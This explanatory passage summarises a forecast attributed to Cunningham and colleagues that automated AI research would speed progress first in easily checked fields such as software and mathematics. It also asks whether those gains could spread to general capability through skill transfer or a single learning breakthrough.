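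Coding and mathematics are unusually easy for a model to practise because a computer can check the results immediately. Automated researchers could make models train faster on existing feedback, but they could not make slow feedback arrive sooner. For example, a teacher may wait a year to learn whether a lesson worked.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect progress to accelerate first in areas like software, games and mathematics. They suggest that long-standing mathematical puzzles might be solved while progress in messier subjects remains slow. An AI could then surpass every mathematician and speed up its own development without exceeding adult human cognition in general, because it could still be worse than an average adult at tasks such as supervising a building site.

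The gains might spread to other tasks if the skills carry over. For example, a habit of checking learned in mathematics might help with a tax return or a diagnosis. Capability indexes can't measure how often this happens. A better test would be whether performance on freelance design projects, or on games without instructions, started to improve faster after AI research sped up. GPT-6 Astra's rapid gains on unfamiliar games give the thesis some support, although computers can check the results of those games too.

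Automated researchers could also lead to general capability through a single discovery. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating the model while the model is in use. Such a model could learn from a teacher's occasional successes and failures much as a person does, and could take up an occupation that nobody had prepared it for. An agent might find this algorithm while trying only to raise a benchmark score, but finding it may take a different skill from making many small, measurable improvements.
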